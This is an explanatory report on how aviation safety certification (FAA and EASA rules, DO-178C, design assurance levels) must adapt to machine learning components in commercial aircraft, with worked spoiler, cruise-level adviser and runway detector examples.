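# Safety, security and reliability requirements for AI in commercial aircraft, and how industry research shapes them

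## How aircraft systems are certified and why machine learning does not fit

Certification is an aviation authority's finding that an aircraft or its equipment meets the airworthiness rules. An airliner must be certified before it can carry passengers, and certification covers its electronics and software as well as its wings and engines. Manufacturers now want some of that equipment to use machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a talk from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, lists possible uses ranging from advice on the best flight level to collision avoidance and landing by camera.

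The certifying authorities are the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU. Other organisations write much of the detailed engineering guidance. SAE International, a professional society of engineers, publishes the standards for aircraft and systems as a whole. RTCA, a non-profit body, publishes those for airborne software and electronic hardware. The European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment (EUROCAE) issues matching editions under its own numbers. For example, RTCA's DO-178C and EUROCAE's ED-12C are the same software standard. When an authority recognises such a standard, it becomes a "means of compliance", which is a method the authority accepts for showing that a design meets a rule. A manufacturer may propose a different method but must persuade the authority that it works.

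### From hazard to allowed probability

Section 25.1309 of the US federal aviation regulations is the central rule on systems for large aeroplanes. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, describes how to comply with the rule and replaced a 1988 version of the circular.

The work begins with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list the functions of the aircraft and its systems and ask what would happen if each one stopped working, or worked when it should not. They call each resulting state of the aircraft a failure condition and assign it a severity class. The class limits how often the condition may occur on average per flight hour. Engineers calculate this average by dividing the number of occurrences they predict over the life of all aircraft of the type by the total hours those aircraft will fly.

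| Severity class | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | Design assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, a little more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Much smaller margins, a crew under strain, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | A crew too burdened to be reliable, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ | B |
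| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |

The probability limits are order-of-magnitude figures. The FAA will accept a result within a factor of two of the limit for a major condition, and within a factor of three for a hazardous or catastrophic one. In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however improbable that failure is, so designers have to assume that any single part will fail.

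The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to accident statistics from the 1970s. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* explains that there were then about four accidents per million flight hours. If aircraft systems accounted for a tenth of them, that made four per ten million hours. The objective was to do better, so the target for all systems together became less than one per ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness then divides this allowance equally among 100 potentially fatal failure conditions, a round number assumed for a large aircraft rather than counted on a particular one, which gives each condition 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

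### One function, from hazard to tested code

The last column of the table gives the design assurance level, a grade from A to E that sets how thoroughly engineers must develop and check a function. Four standards govern this work. ARP4761A covers the safety assessment, and ARP4754B covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, including how levels are assigned. DO-178C then applies to the software and DO-254 to the complex electronics.

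A hypothetical ground spoiler function shows how they connect. Ground spoilers are panels on top of the wing that rise after touchdown to reduce lift and press the wheels on to the runway. Suppose safety engineers use ARP4761A to classify "ground spoilers extend in flight" as catastrophic. The limit on the probability of this failure is then 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and the function gets level A.

Under ARP4754B, the systems engineers write a requirement that the spoilers shall extend only if the pilot has armed them and both main landing gear legs report weight on the wheels. They also choose an architecture that can meet the probability limit. A gear sensor might wrongly report "on the ground" once in 100,000 hours. If the two sensors are independent, and somebody notices a failed one before the next flight, the probability that both fail during the same one-hour flight is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or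 10⁻¹⁰, which is within the limit.

The software team takes over the requirement under DO-178C, refines it into more detailed ones, and writes a line of code such as `if armed and left_on_ground and right_on_ground`. Traceability means that an auditor can follow the links from that line up to the hazard, and from the hazard down to the line and its tests.

Testers write their tests from the requirements rather than from the code. They then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests ran. At level C, every statement must have run. At level B, every decision must also have come out both true and false. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough for the spoiler line. In one, all three conditions are true and the spoilers extend. In the other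 three, a different condition is false each time and the spoilers stay down.

Checking which lines of code run during requirements-based tests can reveal unintended code that the tests alone would miss. For example, a programmer might leave in a line, once used in the workshop, that extends the spoilers whenever a maintenance switch is on. Every test would still pass, because no requirement mentions the switch and so no test turns it on. But the coverage report would list the line as never having run, and somebody would have to justify it or delete it. Engineers can therefore argue that the software does what they intended and nothing else. Under DO-254, they make the same argument for electronics by relating each element of the design to a requirement.

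### Software gets rigour, not a failure rate

The spoiler calculation contained two sensors and no software because the FAA distinguishes failures from errors. It defines a failure as an occurrence that stops a part from working as intended, and an error as a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. Errors may cause failures "but are not considered to be failures". Engineers can measure how often a sensor breaks, but a wrong line of code is there from the day of delivery and will give the wrong result on every aircraft of the type whenever the triggering input arrives.

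For a simple device, engineers can find such mistakes by testing every state. Complex systems have too many states to test, or states that nobody can fully list, so the FAA lets applicants rely on disciplined development, with more discipline where the consequences of failure are worse. *AFE 87*, an industry report on machine learning and certification (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020), explains that the safety assessment therefore contains no number for software reliability. Instead, it implicitly assumes that enough rigour keeps design errors from contributing to a hazard. Assigning software Level A does not mean that anyone has measured its failure probability as 10⁻⁹.

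### What a trained model is

Most proposals for machine learning in aircraft use supervised learning, usually with a neural network. Developers collect examples with the right answers attached, such as camera pictures with the position of the runway marked. The network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The weights start out arbitrary, so the network's first answers are useless. A training program repeatedly measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the difference. The developers keep some examples back to test the finished model on inputs not used in training. Success on such inputs is called generalisation, and it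 is essential because the aircraft's camera will never produce exactly the pictures in the training set.

### A known error rate has no place in the scheme

*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) gives the example of a requirement that a model recognise an object with 98% probability. Even when tests confirm that the model meets this requirement, the remaining 2% of outputs are hard to classify. No part has broken, and it is hard to call these outputs errors in the FAA's sense because the model does what its requirement allows. Yet they are wrong, and the developers knew in advance that some would be.

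A model that processes one image a second and gets 2% of them wrong produces 72 wrong outputs an hour. The errors would not be evenly spaced, since a model that misreads one image will probably misread the next, which looks much the same. Many wrong outputs would do no harm. But the limit for even a major failure condition is one in 100,000 hours, so the aircraft needs safeguards to keep the model's errors from causing such failures.

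The model's 2% error rate should not be treated like the failure rate of a sensor, because the model's chance of error depends on the content of its input, unlike the chance that an I-beam or a gear sensor will fail.

Sensor faults occur at random, whatever the sensor is measuring, but a trained network with fixed weights does not fail at random. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer stress in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that its outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, and that similar inputs get consistent answers. Chance determines which inputs the aircraft meets, so an error rate describes a model together with a particular mix of inputs, and it changes when the mix changes. Luettig and colleagues call this data drift, and note that it can make a model fail even if its developers did everything right.

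They see two ways to fit such a component into the safety assessment. Developers could leave the assessment as it is and handle the 2% through requirements and rigour. Or they could give the model a reliability figure and include it in the calculation alongside the sensors, which would mean extending the standards. How to compute that figure is an open research question, and the test hours needed to support it are a separate problem.

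Aviation can accept requirements that include a probability. As Luettig and colleagues point out, it already accepts satellite navigation on the basis of a stated accuracy at 95% probability. But engineers know the main sources of satellite error, such as equipment and geometry, and can correct part of the error with mathematical models. Nobody has a comparable explanation of why a neural network misreads one picture and not another.

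Redundancy is also less effective with machine learning. The two landing gear sensors protect the spoilers because they fail independently, whereas computers running the same network will misread the same image at the same moment. Conventional software has this weakness too, but Redman and colleagues observe that engineers still run copies of it on several computers because they assume it was developed well enough. That assumption does not hold for a model with a known error rate. Developers could train several different networks, but it is unclear how different the data, structure and starting weights must be for the errors to be independent.

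### Requirements that exist only as data

The spoiler example depends on a written requirement that a person can read and check. For many of the tasks that make machine learning attractive, no such requirement exists. Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai (2021), in *EUROCAE WG114*, give pedestrian detection as an example of a problem that is hard to specify. Recognizing a runway in a camera image is no easier to specify. An engineer can write "the system shall locate the runway", but cannot write down which patterns of pixels are a runway in rain, at dusk, or through a scratched lens. That information comes from the training examples instead. According to Luettig and colleagues, the data replace the detailed requirements from which a programmer would normally write code.

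Redman and colleagues do not think a set of examples can do the job of a specification at the present state of practice. The set may be incomplete, and nothing guarantees that it represents the inputs the aircraft will meet. Unlike a written specification, a set of images gives a reader no sure way to judge what the system should do in an untested case. Human review, which is central to the present method, also becomes less dependable, because a network can give a wrong answer after changes to an image that are too slight for a reviewer to see.

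### Weights that trace to nothing

Engineers can explain to an auditor why the spoiler code contains `left_on_ground`, but if asked why a certain weight is 0.37, they can say only that training produced that value. They can print out every weight and connection, but, as Redman and colleagues put it, the information does not describe the intended behaviour. Cofer adds that the surrounding program does not describe it either, because its lines multiply and add, and would be the same if the network had learned an unrelated task.

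Developers can often prune a trained network, removing more than 90% of its weights, with little effect on its results. They can report how little the outputs changed during the tests, but not what a deleted weight would have done. Redman and colleagues compare pruning to deleting dead code, but the comparison is limited because a programmer can say what a deleted line would have done.

### Full coverage from one test

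Structural coverage fails because it becomes too easy to achieve. A computer runs a network by working through the same loop of multiplications and additions for any input, so a single picture makes every statement run. The loop may contain one decision, whether a sum is below zero, and in a network with hundreds of units one picture will almost always produce sums both above and below zero. Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that one test case can reach 100% coverage, whereas the spoiler line, with its three conditions, needed four.

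The perfect coverage score is of almost no use to the testers. In the spoiler program, the unwanted function had its own line of code, so it showed up as a gap. In a network, an unwanted response to some rare picture is stored in the same weights as all the wanted ones, and every test exercises those weights, so no gap appears. Researchers have tried counting active neurons instead of lines, but Luettig and colleagues report that this does not cover behaviour the way line coverage does for ordinary code. Nobody has settled what should replace line coverage for networks.

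The difficulty depends on the software level. Under DO-178C, developers must test level D software against its high-level requirements but show very little about its internal workings. Cofer describes such software as a black box and considers it a sensible place to start. A neural network can come quite close to satisfying the existing rules at this level. From level C upwards, developers must also account for the detailed requirements and the code, which is where the problems with neural networks begin.

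### Two computers, two sets of arithmetic

A small number of well-understood tools turn a programmer's code into the software that runs on the aircraft. Developers train a machine learning model, by contrast, on powerful machines with software never meant for safety-critical use, and then convert it to run on an avionics computer with far less memory and speed. The conversion may round the model's weights, and a different processor may add the same numbers in a different order. Each discrepancy is tiny, but it can change the model's answer when an input is near the boundary between two answers. Test results from the training machine therefore do not automatically hold for the aircraft.

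Faster aircraft hardware would narrow the gap but create new problems. Luettig and colleagues point to chips with several processor cores, features that make timing hard to predict, and vendors unwilling to disclose how their designs work internally. Running the model on an existing, approved computer avoids these problems, but the model has to be smaller.

The tools used to develop machine learning also fit the standards poorly. Under DO-330, the companion standard on software tools, developers must qualify a tool if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody checks its output. A program that stores training data does not fit the standard's categories, even though that data now serves as the requirements. Checking the program's output by hand is impractical with thousands of datasets.

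### What the gap reports concluded

Redman and colleagues found the existing standards "necessary but insufficient". The code that runs a network should still meet DO-178C, and the electronics DO-254, but engineers need further evidence about the model itself. A joint SAE and EUROCAE committee came to a similar view in its 2021 statement of concerns, which SAE International published as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988) and EUROCAE published as *ER-022*.

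The committee compared the existing standards with the way developers build machine learning. Warwick, in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, reported that it found those standards inadequate and concluded that the industry will have to develop new means of compliance. Besides problems with data, traceability and unintended behaviour, the committee warned that designers and pilots may be unable to interpret or justify what a model does, and that the model's uncertain outputs feed into neighbouring systems whose designers expected definite ones. The committee has since been writing ARP6983 / ED-324, the standard meant to close these gaps.

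### Trained once, or still learning

The discussion so far concerns models whose weights stay fixed after training. If a system kept adjusting its weights in flight, it would no longer be the system the authority approved, and two aircraft of the same type could come to behave differently. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA calls models with fixed weights "learned" AI and those that keep adjusting "learning" AI, and it will limit its first approvals to learned AI.

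Developers can still use experience from service to improve a fixed model, but the process is slower. Redman and colleagues recommend that developers collect data from the fleet, select and check it, retrain the model on the ground, and then verify, validate and recertify the result before it flies. Luettig and colleagues object that machine learning depends on regular updates to keep up with changing conditions, while any change to certified software triggers a recertification that can be slow and expensive. They want the standards to provide for continuous recertification. Until the standards do, an airline whose model is out of date will have to keep using it unchanged, restrict its use, or switch it off.

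## What European and US regulators require

EASA and the FAA both accept that the existing methods are inadequate for trained models, but they are developing requirements in a different order. EASA is drafting general requirements and will approve products against them. The FAA works through individual products and expects general requirements to emerge from that experience. Bezzecchi and colleagues call these approaches top-down and bottom-up, respectively.

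### How the AI Act reaches aircraft

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep records, inform users, allow for human oversight, and make the systems accurate, robust and secure.

Aircraft makers do not have to comply with that section directly. Aviation has its own EU law, the Basic Regulation of 2018, which Article 108 of the AI Act amends. Under the amendment, the European Commission must take the Section 2 requirements into account when it adopts detailed aviation rules on AI systems that are safety components. This applies to rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft. EASA prepares these rules for the Commission, so it does most of the work.

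EASA is doing this work under rulemaking task RMT.0742. Under the task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the agency will propose a general framework that addresses Section 2, with generic means of compliance and guidance. It will then adapt the regulations in the areas that Article 108 covers, followed by those in other areas, such as aerodromes. The list of rules to amend has 17 entries, from initial airworthiness to ground handling.

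The AI Act's obligations take effect in phases, but they will apply to aircraft manufacturers only through amendments to aviation regulations. As of September 2026, EASA had not yet proposed those amendments.

### The first proposal, NPA 2025-07

On 10 November 2025, EASA published notice of proposed amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft for public comment and the first result of RMT.0742. According to its title, as given in the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), the NPA contains detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance, and guidance material. The specifications set out what an applicant must achieve, and the guidance material explains them.

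EASA can adopt all three without the Commission. They are soft law, so an applicant may propose another method that is as safe, whereas EU regulations bind everyone they cover. The NPA is only a draft of soft law and is not yet binding.

The draft covers AI that assists people or works with them under their oversight. It applies to supervised learning and, according to *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), to unsupervised learning, in which a program looks for patterns in examples that aren't labelled with the right answers. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) divides the draft's content into AI assurance, human factors and ethics.

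EASA and the training company CAE described the main requirements for Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*:

- Before asking for approval, the applicant must assess the risks, including hazards specific to AI as well as ordinary failures.
- The applicant must define the conditions in which the system will work, and show that the training, validation and test data represent those conditions. The datasets must be independent of one another, and their origins traceable.
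- The system may not go on learning in service. Developers have to retrain it offline and introduce each new version through a controlled, documented change.
- The organisation must set measurable performance indicators, watch for deviations once the system is in use, and keep records that an investigator can follow.

EASA will also limit how critical the first systems may be. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it will initially accept only machine learning constituents that contain no level A or B items. The agency will not lower a constituent's level just because the constituent is a small part of a larger system. These limits exclude, for example, a network that uses camera images to land an airliner with nothing else to catch its mistakes.

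The comment period on the NPA closed in March 2026, and Ryan found in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would connect the general framework to the regulations for each area of aviation. Airworthiness engineers need it to know how the general requirements fit with the rules on aircraft systems.

### EASA's AI levels

EASA grades an AI system by how much authority it has relative to its user. The descriptions in the table follow EASA (2026), a paper the agency presented to Asia-Pacific regulators in September. The examples are illustrative. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists two of them, traffic detection and landing by camera, among its aircraft uses.

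| AI level | What the system does | Aircraft example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct contact with the user and no link to a decision | A model that removes noise from sensor recordings before storage |
| 1 | Supports a person who is gathering information, analysing it or deciding | A camera system that points out nearby aircraft, or a function that suggests a cruising level |
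| 2 | Takes decisions or actions automatically under human oversight | A system that lines the aircraft up with the runway by camera while the pilot watches and can take over |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | A cargo aircraft that chooses an airport and lands with nobody on board |

Levels 1 to 3 each have two sub-levels. For example, a Level 1A system helps a person take in information, while a Level 1B system helps them make decisions. A person can override a Level 3A system but not a Level 3B system.

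The AI level is separate from the design assurance level, so a system can be low on one scale and high on the other. A Level 1 display that fails to show an approaching aircraft could contribute to a collision, while a Level 2 system that adjusts the cabin lighting by itself could do little harm. EASA therefore uses both levels to decide how much evidence to ask for.

Pilots dispute whether Level 2 should exist. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers, and it warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority. It also considers AI unsuitable for safety-critical work if nobody can follow how it reaches its output. Applied literally, that test would exclude most neural networks, including those that only advise. The dispute may not matter in practice for some time.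 Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035, or Level 3B systems before 2050.

### What the concept papers add

EASA published its thinking in a series of concept papers so that early applicants would not have to wait for the new rules. EASA (2024) describes Issue 2, which covers Levels 1 and 2 and is the basis for RMT.0742. Much of Issue 2 concerns learning assurance, the planned actions meant to find and correct errors in the training process.

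EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 3 in June and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that earned a reward. Developers have no set of examples with right answers to check the result against. Reviewers would have to examine the reward and the simulator instead, because a mistake in either teaches the program the wrong behavior.

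Symbolic AI draws conclusions from written facts and rules, as in an expert system for diagnosing faults. It fits the existing standards more easily because a person can read each rule and trace it to a requirement. However, a large set of rules may still interact in unforeseen ways.

At Level 2, an applicant can count on a pilot to notice some errors and take over. At Level 3, the responsible person may be far away or absent, so the applicant would have to show that the system copes without that help.

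A concept paper is not binding, but EASA applies its content to individual projects through certification review items, which record how an applicant will deal with a particular question, and special conditions, which add requirements for a novel feature. An applicant must meet any special condition set for its project to get the certificate. EASA has already used this procedure with several manufacturers and suppliers. Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* named runway overrun warning systems as the likely first approvals, followed by traffic detection.

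### The FAA's seven principles

The FAA's July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a plan, so it creates no obligations, but its seven principles show how the agency intends to treat applicants.

The FAA's first principle is to work within the existing aviation system. US rules on aircraft equipment are performance-based: the equipment must do its job, and its failures must stay within acceptable limits. The FAA expects these rules to be adequate for learned AI, whose weights stay fixed after training. But applicants lack an accepted way to show compliance, because training breaks the usual links between requirements and design.

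Three more principles concern the order of work. The FAA wants to introduce AI incrementally because it doubts that one guideline could define the right evidence for every application. It wants engineers to use what it calls the safety continuum by gaining experience where society accepts more risk, such as in experimental aircraft and small drones, before they turn to scheduled passenger flights. It also separates learned AI from learning AI, and regards learning AI as a research topic. In 2024 the FAA thought internationally harmonised methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible within three to five years.

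The FAA also intends to rely on industry consensus standards as they become available. Its roadmap focuses on safety and excludes the wider social effects of AI because they are outside the agency's authority. The FAA considers bias only when it affects safety, for example if a system that monitors pilots' health worked less well for some ethnic groups.

EASA's scope is broader, partly because the AI Act's is. One objective in EASA's *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence* is to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias. Another, for Level 2, is that the system must carry no risk of creating attachment or manipulating its user. This objective is clearly relevant to a conversational assistant, but an applicant whose network finds runways will presumably have little to write about it.

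The FAA's remaining principle is to avoid personifying AI. It treats AI as an algorithm or a computer, and holds that it can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot. The FAA reasons that automation moves responsibility from the pilot to the designer, and that describing AI as a colleague obscures who is responsible. Such language may also lead pilots to expect the system to fail the way a person does. The FAA avoids speaking of trust in AI, whereas EASA calls its programme "AI trustworthiness" and describes Level 2 as "human-AI teaming". EASA does not hold machines responsible for anything, but its terms could lead to the misunderstanding that worries the FAA.

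### Issue papers

An FAA issue paper records how the agency and an applicant will settle a novel certification question in one project. In a machine learning project, the applicant begins with a white paper that describes the network, its intended use, its operational design domain, the data and training procedure, and the test results. The two sides then negotiate a method of compliance, and the FAA approves an issue paper that sets it out. Collins Aerospace obtained an issue paper this way for a function that recommends cruising levels.

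The issue paper records what the FAA will accept as proof that this project meets the rule, but it does not change the rule. If the rules have no suitable safety standard for a novel feature, the FAA must issue special conditions, which do bind the applicant.

The FAA can turn the lessons of several issue papers into a certification position paper, which later applicants can cite without negotiating again. Once the policy is stable, the FAA can publish it as an advisory circular, which describes an acceptable method but does not require it, as AC 25.1309-1B does.

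The FAA's *Q1 2026 Small Airplane Issues List* (2026), which covers small aeroplanes rather than airliners, puts AI in a category with the note "No standards or guidance in place yet". An applicant who wants to use AI has to contact the FAA's policy division and may need an issue paper. By contrast, an applicant who wants to install rechargeable lithium batteries can cite published position papers, and needs an issue paper only to depart from them.

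The roadmap had scheduled more by then: a draft policy statement and a draft memo on machine learning for the end of 2024, and the first position papers for the first quarter of 2026. The list is dated 30 March 2026, at the end of that quarter. Six months later, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* showed no draft policy on any subject.

Congress may push the FAA to move faster. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill before the U.S. Congress that would require the FAA to publish a plan for improving the issue paper process. The bill mainly concerns electric air taxis, but its text applies to applications for type certificates generally. It also calls for stable policy where practicable and the greatest possible use of industry standards, both of which could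 help applicants using machine learning.

### Six things to measure

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model. It expects an applicant to write requirements for each and then show that the installed system meets those requirements.

One example is a function that advises pilots on cruising level. The level at which an airliner burns least fuel depends on factors including its weight, the wind and the temperature. If an established program calculates this level but is too slow for the aircraft's computer, developers could train a small network to imitate it. The crew would check the network's suggestion and, if they agreed, ask air traffic control for the new level. Bad advice would waste fuel or add a little work, so safety engineers would class the failure condition as minor and assign assurance level D.

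The definitions below come from Bezzecchi and colleagues, and the checks are hypothetical.

| Characteristic | What the FAA means by it | A check on the cruise-level adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the modelling data | Compare its suggestions with the slow program's answers |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside its operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | See what it suggests when somebody enters an impossible weight |
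| Expected error | A statistical measure of error when the model makes predictions | Estimate the average error on flights that played no part in training |
| Level of confidence | A quantitative assessment of how good the output is | Show with 95% confidence that fewer than one suggestion in 1,000 is off by more than 2,000 feet |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes | Confirm that one degree of temperature does not move the suggestion by several thousand feet |
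| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid input values | Look for gaps, such as heavy aircraft in very cold air |

The adviser suits this scheme unusually well because the slow program can give the right answer for any flight and the inputs are only a few numbers. With five inputs and ten values for each, 100,000 examples would cover every combination.

A camera system that takes grey-scale pictures with a million pixels and 256 shades can produce 256 to the power of one million different pictures, a number with more than two million digits. Most of these pictures are meaningless noise, and nobody can list the rest. "Completeness" therefore has to mean coverage of conditions such as weather, light and runway type, and people have to decide which conditions to count.

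The FAA also defines intended behaviour more broadly than ordinary usage does, counting any model output as intended if the input lies inside the operational design domain. A strange answer to a normal input is therefore an error to be measured statistically, not unintended behaviour. The applicant's work then depends heavily on the expected error and the completeness of the data, because a rare wrong response inside the domain may never appear in the test set.

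### The same adviser in Europe

EASA would place the cruise-level adviser at AI Level 1B because it supports a decision the pilot makes. The assurance level would still be D. Until the new specifications take effect, EASA would work from the concept papers.

| | FAA | EASA |
|---|---|---|
| Grading | Level D | Level D and AI Level 1B |
| Evidence about the model | Requirements and results for the six characteristics | Learning assurance, in proportion to the risk |
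| Crew | Existing human-factors rules for automation | Human-factors objectives for AI, including explanations that a pilot can use |
| Ethics | None | An assessment that includes unfair bias |
| In service | The aircraft's normal safety monitoring | Data recording and monitoring designed for the AI |
| Record of the agreement | Issue paper | Certification review item or special condition |

Developers could use much of the same engineering work for both EASA and the FAA. Both authorities want to know the operating conditions, the source of the data and the test results, and would have developers show that the model maintains its performance on the aircraft's computer. EASA's concept paper also calls for measurable bounds on generalisation, which overlap with the FAA's expected error and level of confidence.

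EASA's learning assurance mainly concerns how the developers worked, whereas the FAA's six characteristics concern the finished model. The FAA has criticised the draft of ARP6983 / ED-324 for emphasising the development process over evaluation of the deployed product. This position departs from the FAA's own practice with conventional software, for which it accepts a rigorous process and does not ask for an error rate.

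The FAA's position makes sense for a trained model, because a careful development process may still produce a network with a dangerous flaw. But measuring the network's performance on a sample of inputs reveals little about rare cases outside that sample. For more critical functions, applicants will probably need evidence about both the development process and the network's measured performance.

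### The case for each route

The European approach gives a company requirements to design to before it has spent much money. Anyone can comment on the draft, and the same terms will apply to aircraft, air traffic control and drones. The weakness is that EASA has to write requirements for technology that aviation has little experience operating. It has tried to make up for this through joint research with industry and its early applications.

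The FAA bases each requirement on a real product. "We verify each feature by its behavior and its effect on system safety," an engineer named Ford says in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, adding that the choice of implementation should not matter. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* likewise favours incremental rules that begin with lower-risk uses. The association represents US manufacturers, who have an interest in rules that follow their products.

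Ford's argument works for the cruise-level adviser, where a pilot can judge the output and a mistake has minor consequences. It is weaker from level C upwards, where existing standards also require evidence about the software's inner workings.

The FAA concedes in its roadmap that working out methods project by project has another drawback. The approach is flexible, but uncertainty about what the FAA will accept discourages companies from bringing products to market. An agreement made for one project is also of limited help to the next applicant until the FAA generalises it.

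### What divergence costs

Manufacturers sell the same airliner models worldwide. The FAA and EASA can usually accept much of each other's work under a bilateral safety agreement, and common standards make this practical. For example, both recognise DO-178C / ED-12C, so a company can prepare one set of software evidence for both regulators.

Machine learning has no such standard yet. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, warn that a company may have to certify the same function twice, and that the added cost would probably keep machine learning out of aircraft. A valuable function may justify that cost, but for something like the cruise-level adviser, which saves a modest amount of fuel, a second approval could easily cost more than it is worth.

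Bezzecchi and colleagues see ARP6983 / ED-324 as the best way to align the European and US systems, although the first edition was to cover only levels C and D. The FAA objects to the standard's emphasis on process, while EASA wants it to cover air traffic systems as well as aircraft and to be ready in time for RMT.0742. Until both authorities recognise it, Bezzecchi and colleagues advise companies to build machine learning components in a modular way and prepare to meet the stricter authority's requirement on each point. They also propose that the authorities review some pilot projects together.

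In June 2026, the FAA and EASA agreed to expand their cooperation at a conference in Chantilly, Virginia. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that they plan to harmonise approval of advanced aviation technologies and speed up the introduction of automated flight-deck systems, with regular reviews by their leaders. This could help applicants using machine learning, but it is a political commitment that mentions automated flight decks rather than AI. It does not oblige either agency to accept the other's finding on a trained model.

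## Assuring the data and the training process

Engineers usually draw avionics development as a V. The left side runs down from requirements to code, and the right side runs up through the tests, each of which checks the work at the same level on the left. For machine learning, EASA and the joint SAE and EUROCAE committee that is writing ARP6983 / ED-324 both put two Vs side by side to make a W. In the committee's version, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, developers specify, train and test a model in the first V, and build it into aircraft software or electronics in the second.

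EASA calls this work learning assurance. It has to find and correct errors in training and show that the model also works on new or disturbed inputs.

A detector that finds the runway in pictures from a camera in the aircraft's nose illustrates each step. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues worked through the early steps for such a detector in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024). ODD stands for operational design domain. Their detector draws a box around the runway. A second stage finds the runway's four corners inside the box, and ordinary geometry then gives the aircraft's position.

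### The machine learning constituent

Under the existing standards, systems engineers pass a requirement directly to a software or electronics team, whose product is an "item". ARP6983 / ED-324 adds a layer between the system and the item, called the machine learning constituent. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, defines a constituent as one or more models and the data processing they need to run, which developers assure as a single entity. In the runway example, the constituent contains all three stages.

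A software team cannot refine the requirement "find the runway" into detailed requirements, so the data and training work has to be done before the DO-178C process can begin. The extra layer covers that work. It also helps when developers split a model across several items, for example by preparing the images on an ordinary processor and running the network on a graphics chip. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers must put the parts together before they can assess whether the network still performs as it did after training.

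DO-297 added a similar layer for integrated modular avionics, in which several aircraft functions share a computer. The system standards above the new AI layer and the software and electronics standards below it stay unchanged, so the committee does not have to reopen documents that the whole industry uses.

### Requirements for the constituent

The developers use the system requirements and the assurance level to write requirements for the constituent. EASA wants these to cover safety, security, functions, operation and interfaces. The developers also have to specify how the constituent will detect inputs outside its domain and what data it will record. Reviewers then check that the requirements are correct and complete.

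Requirements for a trained model are often statistical. Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* that when no formula links inputs to outputs, developers cannot specify the expected output for a given input, but they can limit the average error. A requirement for the runway detector might read: "In at least 97% of pictures taken inside the operational design domain, the box shall contain the whole runway, with no more than 10 pixels to spare on any side." The numbers are invented, but Cappi and colleagues describe an acceptable box similarly.

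Some requirements emerge only during data collection or training. EASA wants developers to send these back to the safety engineers, because a choice that looks purely technical can create a hazard. Suppose the developers find that the detector confuses parallel runways and decide to limit it to airports with one runway. The safety engineers then have to consider what happens if a pilot uses it somewhere else.

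### From flight conditions to pictures

The next step is to derive the constituent's operational design domain from the conditions in which the system will operate. Cappi and colleagues began with the geometry of a landing. The aircraft has to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the aiming point on the runway, between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees above it, and within 4 degrees of the centreline. They also limited how far the aircraft may be turned, pitched or banked.

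The network receives pixels rather than distances and angles, so the developers must work out from these ranges where in the frame the runway can appear and how large it will look. They also need parameters that apply only to camera images. EASA's examples include brightness, contrast and blur from vibration.

Cappi and colleagues then asked which features a person would use to recognise a runway. The four-sided shape and the main markings are essential. A nearby control tower may support the decision, but the colour of the surrounding vegetation should make no difference. After training, developers can analyse the network and compare the features it relies on with this list. If it relies on the colour of the grass, they have to change the data or retrain.

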